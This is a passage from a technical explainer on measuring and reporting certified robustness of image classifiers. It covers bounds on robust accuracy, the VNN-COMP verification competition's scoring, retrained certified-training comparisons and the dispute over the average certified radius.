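The certified accuracy is 61.0%. The true robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly on the whole perturbation set, is between 61.0% and 73.0%, because the 610 certified images are robust and the 120 undecided ones may be. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues use the same two bounds, the certified share and one minus the share on which an attack succeeds. The share on which an attack succeeds has to include the 180 images that the network misclassifies without any perturbation. Subtracting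 only the other 90 would give an upper bound of 91%, which is above the network's ordinary accuracy of 82%.

Dividing the number of certified images by the number classified correctly gives 610/820, or 74.4%, which is the share of correct predictions that have certificates. Here it exceeds the 73.0% upper limit on robust accuracy, so it cannot be the network's robust accuracy. This measure can also make a poor network look good. If a network classifies only 100 of the 1,000 images correctly and 95 of those have certificates, it scores 95%, but its certified accuracy is 9.5%.

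The gap of 12 percentage points between the bounds comes from the limits of the verifier and the attack. With more time, a complete verifier might certify 80 of the undecided images and find counterexamples for the other 40, which would bring both bounds to 69.0%. If the 1,000 images are a random sample, each bound also has a separate sampling error of about three percentage points either way.

The names of these quantities vary between papers. Brau and colleagues call the true value "robust accuracy" and the lower bound "certified robust accuracy", while Maleki and colleagues use "robust accuracy" for the lower bound. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024), a comparison of training methods, reports an "adversarial accuracy" measured with attacks, so it is an upper bound. Verified error is 100% minus certified accuracy. In the example it is 39.0%, which includes 120 images on which nobody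 has found an error.

### Why an average over pairs misleads

A verifier that works on one rival at a time also produces a count of certified pairs. With ten classes, the 1,000 images have 9,000 image-rival pairs. Suppose the verifier certifies 95% of them and fails on the other 450. If each failure is on a different image, 450 images lack a class-versus-all certificate and only 55% have one. If the failures are concentrated on 50 images, nine per image, 95% have one.

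If each input has K − 1 rival classes and a share t of the input-rival pairs has no certificate, the share of inputs without a class-versus-all certificate lies between t and (K − 1)t, capped at 100%. With 100 classes, it is possible to certify 95% of pairs and still have no input with a class-versus-all certificate. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, if 99.9% of pairs are certified, the share of inputs with a class-versus-all certificate can be anywhere from 0.1% to 99.9%.

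Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh train on the pairwise average but rightly report only verified error. A pairwise average can show which rival classes cause the failures, but it should appear only alongside the class-versus-all figure.

### What a complete statement contains

A certified result should be stated with its norm, the value of ε and the scale on which ε is measured. A certificate in one norm may imply only a much weaker one in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a certificate for a Euclidean distance of 36/255 implies one for per-pixel changes of only about 0.65/255, and a certificate for per-pixel changes of 2/255 implies one for a Euclidean distance of only 2/255. LipNeXt's 73.2% at a Euclidean distance of 36/255 therefore can't be ranked against a figure for per-pixel changes of 2/255.

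The scale of ε matters because many programs normalise pixel values before the network receives them. If a program divides each value by a standard deviation of 0.25, then ε = 0.03 in normalised units is 0.0075, or about 2/255, on the original scale from 0 to 1. A reader who isn't told the scale would probably take 0.03 to mean about 8/255.

Researchers should also state which test images they used and how they chose them. In the main comparison by Zhang, Cheng and Hsieh, the errors on unaltered images and under attack are all multiples of 1/256, but the verified errors are not, so the researchers seem to have measured the first two on only 256 images. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, their weighted ensemble lowered the error on unaltered images from 11.33% to 9.77%, which would be a difference of four images.

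A certificate can concern either the true label or the predicted one, and the totals differ. If 100 of the 180 misclassified images in the example also had stable predictions, a count based on predicted labels would be 71.0% instead of 61.0%. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues define robustness by the predicted label in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They drew 1,000 MNIST images and ran α,β-CROWN on a six-layer network at ε = 0.03. It certified 402 images, found counterexamples for 313 and timed out on 125, for a total of 840. Their table doesn't account for the other 160. The certified share is 47.9% of the images listed, or 40.2% of the images drawn. The outcomes add up to 1,000 for one of their CIFAR-10 networks and 667 for another, so the shares for those two networks aren't comparable.

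In the same study, Afzal and colleagues examined whether a person would regard each counterexample as an error, since an altered "0" may really look like a "6". They used a group of other networks to classify the altered images, and report that 6.9% of the new labels were acceptable on MNIST and 1.95% on CIFAR-10. Those rates match only the first network and ε in each table. The counts for all the networks give rates of 5.7% and 3.4%. The researchers also checked one MNIST network's 695 counterexamples by hand and judged 79 of them (11.4%) acceptable. The upper bound on robust accuracy counts every counterexample as a failure, including those judged acceptable, as the formal definition requires.

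The verifier, its version, the time limit and the hardware all affect how many images remain undecided. The version also helps readers check whether a result predates the fix for a known bug. The time limit should be stated as per image or per rival class, since 100 seconds per rival can allow far more total time than 100 seconds per image.

A certified result should also state the arithmetic precision used. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated the property on the machine that ran the verifier but not on the machine that checked the result, because the same input gave different outputs on different hardware. α,β-CROWN can run in 32-bit or 64-bit arithmetic.

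For randomized smoothing, the statement also needs the details listed earlier, including the number of samples and the failure probability α for each image.

A full statement for the made-up network could read: "On 1,000 randomly chosen test images, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel on the 0–1 scale, α,β-CROWN (version given, 32-bit, one A10G GPU, 1,000 seconds per image) certified the true label on 61.0%. A further 27.0% were misclassified or had a counterexample, and 12.0% were undecided."

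### How the verification competition scores answers

VNN-COMP, the yearly verification competition, penalizes wrong answers heavily. In 2025 a tool received 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, 0 for "unknown", a timeout or a crash, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. Tools earn no bonus for finishing before the time limit.

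The competition groups its problems into benchmarks, each with a total time limit that is in principle at most about six hours. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score in proportion to their points. On the 2026 version of the aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, for instance, the tool nnenum solved 183 of 186 problems and got one wrong. That gave it 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 points against the leaders' 1,860, for a score of 90.3. The final ranking is based on each tool's total score across all benchmarks.

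A benchmark score can't fall below zero, so further wrong answers carry no penalty once a tool's total on that benchmark is negative. On the same benchmark, a new tool called Agate had 46 wrong answers and −6,050 points, which counted as zero.

When tools disagree about a problem, a valid counterexample means that every claimed proof for that problem counts as wrong. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings with different tests of validity. In one, a counterexample is valid only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network. The other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

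| Tool (2025) | Score, no tolerance | Wrong answers | Score, with tolerance | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 0 | 1,600.0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 5 | 1,360.1 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 0 | 1,218.5 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 2 | 954.6 | 20 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 0 | 697.3 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 0 | 740.8 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 55 | 529.0 | 437 |

The tolerance changes the order of NNV and nnenum, although the tools' answers are the same in both rankings. A difference of one part in a million in the judging rule reclassifies hundreds of correct proofs as wrong. For every tool, the number of accepted proofs falls by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rises. SobolBox, for example, goes from 1,122 proofs to 740 and from 55 wrong answers to 437, a change of 382 in each.

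The 2026 edition kept the same point system but tightened the check on counterexamples, as described earlier. Its main track had 3,373 problems across 24 benchmarks. The table shows the five best tools and SuperSimple, which came ninth.

| Tool (2026) | Score | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
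| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,028 | 963 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

Ladner and colleagues count false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples together as wrong answers. Agate has the most, with 955. Its developer attributes the poor result partly to a late bug that produced invalid counterexamples, which are much less dangerous in a verifier than false proofs.

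SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a standard attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, without search. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that exhaustive search matters far more for proving robustness than for refuting it. However, SuperSimple has results on only 17 benchmarks, and some benchmarks exclude the easy proofs.

A competition result isn't a certified accuracy, partly because the benchmark can exclude images that are easy to certify. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out every image that plain CROWN can certify. Of the remaining 200 problems, α,β-CROWN proved 127 and refuted 33, while SuperSimple proved none. α,β-CROWN's winning score of 63.5% is a success rate on problems chosen to be hard, so it doesn't estimate the share of CIFAR-100 images that can be certified.

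The scores don't measure progress from year to year either, because each one is relative to that year's best tool. α,β-CROWN scored about 98% of the maximum in both years, on different sets of benchmarks. On a 2026 benchmark of networks trained for certification, it scored 100 by solving 38 of 60 problems. Ladner and colleagues suggest adding benchmarks designed to track progress over time.

### Reading certified-training results

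To compare verifiers, researchers should run them on the same networks. To compare training methods, they should use the same verifier with the same time limit. Mao and colleagues point out that papers on certified training often break the second rule. Because verification takes so much computation, authors copy results from earlier papers that used different verifiers and budgets. Authors also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the older ones.

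Mao and colleagues therefore retrained six methods on one seven-layer convolutional design, tuned each of them, and evaluated all the networks with the verifier MN-BaB for up to 1,000 seconds per image. Two of the methods, interval training and CROWN-IBP with loss fusion, use sound bounds during training. The other four use estimates that can be too low:

- SABR finds a bad input with an attack and computes interval bounds only for a small box around it.
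- TAPS uses intervals for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- STAPS combines the two ideas.
- MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the loss under attack and the interval loss.

A training loss can be unsound without making the certificates unsound, since the certificates come from a verifier that runs on the finished network.

Certified accuracy was higher than the published figure in 26 of the 30 combinations of method, data set and ε. Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to better tuning, stronger regularisation against overfitting, and corrections to how earlier code handled batch normalisation, which rescales values inside the network. The table compares interval training with the best of the other five methods.

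| Data set and ε | Intervals, published | Intervals, retrained | Best other method, published | Best other method, retrained | Lead, published | Lead, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.95% | 98.26% | 98.39% | 98.52% | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.10% | 93.80% | 93.62% | 93.95% | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 52.85% | 55.99% | 63.24% | 64.41% | 10.39 | 8.42 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.97% | 35.28% | 35.44% | 35.41% | 0.47 | 0.13 |
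| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 17.87% | 19.82% | 26.09% | 27.73% | 8.22 | 7.91 |

The newer methods keep most of their lead in certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the lead shrinks to 0.13 percentage points, or 13 of 10,000 test images. Ordinary accuracy there still rises from 48.51% with intervals to 54.28% with MTL-IBP. Certified accuracy alone does not show this gain, so a comparison should always include both.

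Accuracy under attack is an upper bound on the accuracy a better verifier could certify. For the MTL-IBP network on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, certified accuracy is 64.41% and accuracy under attack is 67.69%, so the true robust accuracy lies between the two. At 8/255 the interval is only 35.41% to 36.02%, so a better verifier could raise the certified accuracy by at most 0.61 percentage points.

For networks trained only on attacked images, the interval is almost useless. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, one such network had 93.83% accuracy under attack. Mao and colleagues put its certified accuracy at about zero because the verifier certified none of the first ten images in the time allowed. Those failures are good evidence that certification is hard, but even if the ten images were a random sample, they would rule out only certified accuracies above about 26% at 95% confidence.

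How much accuracy certified training loses also depends strongly on ε. A network of the same design with ordinary training classifies 91.27% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 78.82% for MTL-IBP at 2/255 and 54.28% at 8/255. Training on attacked images for 8/255 keeps this accuracy at 78.71%, but the resulting network is robust on at most 35.93% of images, and the MTL-IBP network for 8/255 is proven robust on nearly as many.

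More recent figures come from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP and contributed to the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues give results for all 10,000 test images per network, using α,β-CROWN with a limit of 1,000 seconds. The last column adds the timeouts to the certified images, on the assumption that every other image was misclassified or had a counterexample.

| Data set and ε | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Robust accuracy at most |
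|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

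In the first two rows, the standard network has clearly higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may well be more robust, because its 1,433 timeouts are more than enough to reverse the order. Running the timeouts for all six networks one after another would take about 35 days.

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has risen from Mao and colleagues' 64.41% to 66.04%. The verifier also changed, so this rise doesn't prove that training has made networks more robust. A perfect verifier might have certified up to 67.69% on the older network. Ordinary accuracy rose from 78.82% to 83.54%, which is better evidence of progress because it doesn't depend on any verifier. At 8/255, certified accuracy has hardly moved since the 35.44% published for MTL-IBP in 2024.

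### The dispute over the average certified radius

Methods that return a radius for each input, especially randomized smoothing, often come with another summary figure, the average certified radius. It is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, with a radius of zero for every input that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. If $R_i$ is the radius of input i and CA(r) is the certified accuracy at radius r, then

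$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N R_i = \int_0^\infty \mathrm{CA}(r)\,dr,$$

because each input adds 1/N to the certified accuracy at every radius below its own. The average is therefore the area under the curve of certified accuracy.

The main objection is that easy inputs dominate the average radius. When the rival classes are merged, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where p is the vote share of the top class, and it rises very steeply as p approaches 1. Raising the share from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.76σ to the radius. An input with a 50% share, which has no certificate, would have to reach about 78% to gain as much. A training method can therefore raise the average by increasing the vote share on images that were already safe while leaving hard ones uncertified.

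In the extreme case, the classifier ignores its input and always answers "cat". It is right on 10% of CIFAR-10 and gives the same answer on every noisy copy of an image. With 100,000 samples and α = 0.001, each correctly classified image gets a radius of 3.81σ, so the average over the test set is 0.38σ. At σ = 2 the average is 0.76, higher than the 0.50 and 0.61 in Voráček's comparison of real classifiers at σ = 1. Increasing σ raises the average without limit.

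The average also depends on the sampling budget, which can change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose classifier X gives the right class all of the votes on 40% of images, and classifier Y gives it 95% of the votes on 80% of images. Both fail on their remaining images.

| Samples per image | Average radius of X | Average radius of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.98σ | about 1.15σ |
| 100,000 | 1.52σ | about 1.30σ |

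Y certifies twice as many images as X at every radius up to about 1.4σ, but X has the higher average with the larger budget.

Defenders of the average can reply that certified accuracy at one radius is also biased, because researchers can tune a network for that radius and neglect all others. The average takes every radius into account, and it always ranks one classifier above another if the first has higher certified accuracy at every radius. Reporting the "cat" classifier's ordinary accuracy of 10% beside its average would keep readers from being misled.

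These replies work best when the classifier stays the same, as in Voráček's comparison of two ways to compute a radius from the votes, where neither can gain by sacrificing hard images in training. They are much weaker for comparisons between training methods, where the curves often cross and the average hides the trade-off. Ordinary accuracy can reveal the "cat" classifier, but it may not reveal a network that still classifies hard images correctly and has lost only their certificates.

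Limiting each radius to the largest distance that matters in the application removes much of the problem. With a limit of σ, X averages 0.4σ and Y averages 0.8σ, whichever of the two budgets the researchers use. But choosing that limit requires the same judgement as choosing an ε, so the average loses its main advantage. Researchers comparing training methods can learn more from the whole curve of certified accuracy, together with its values at a few radii they chose before seeing the results.
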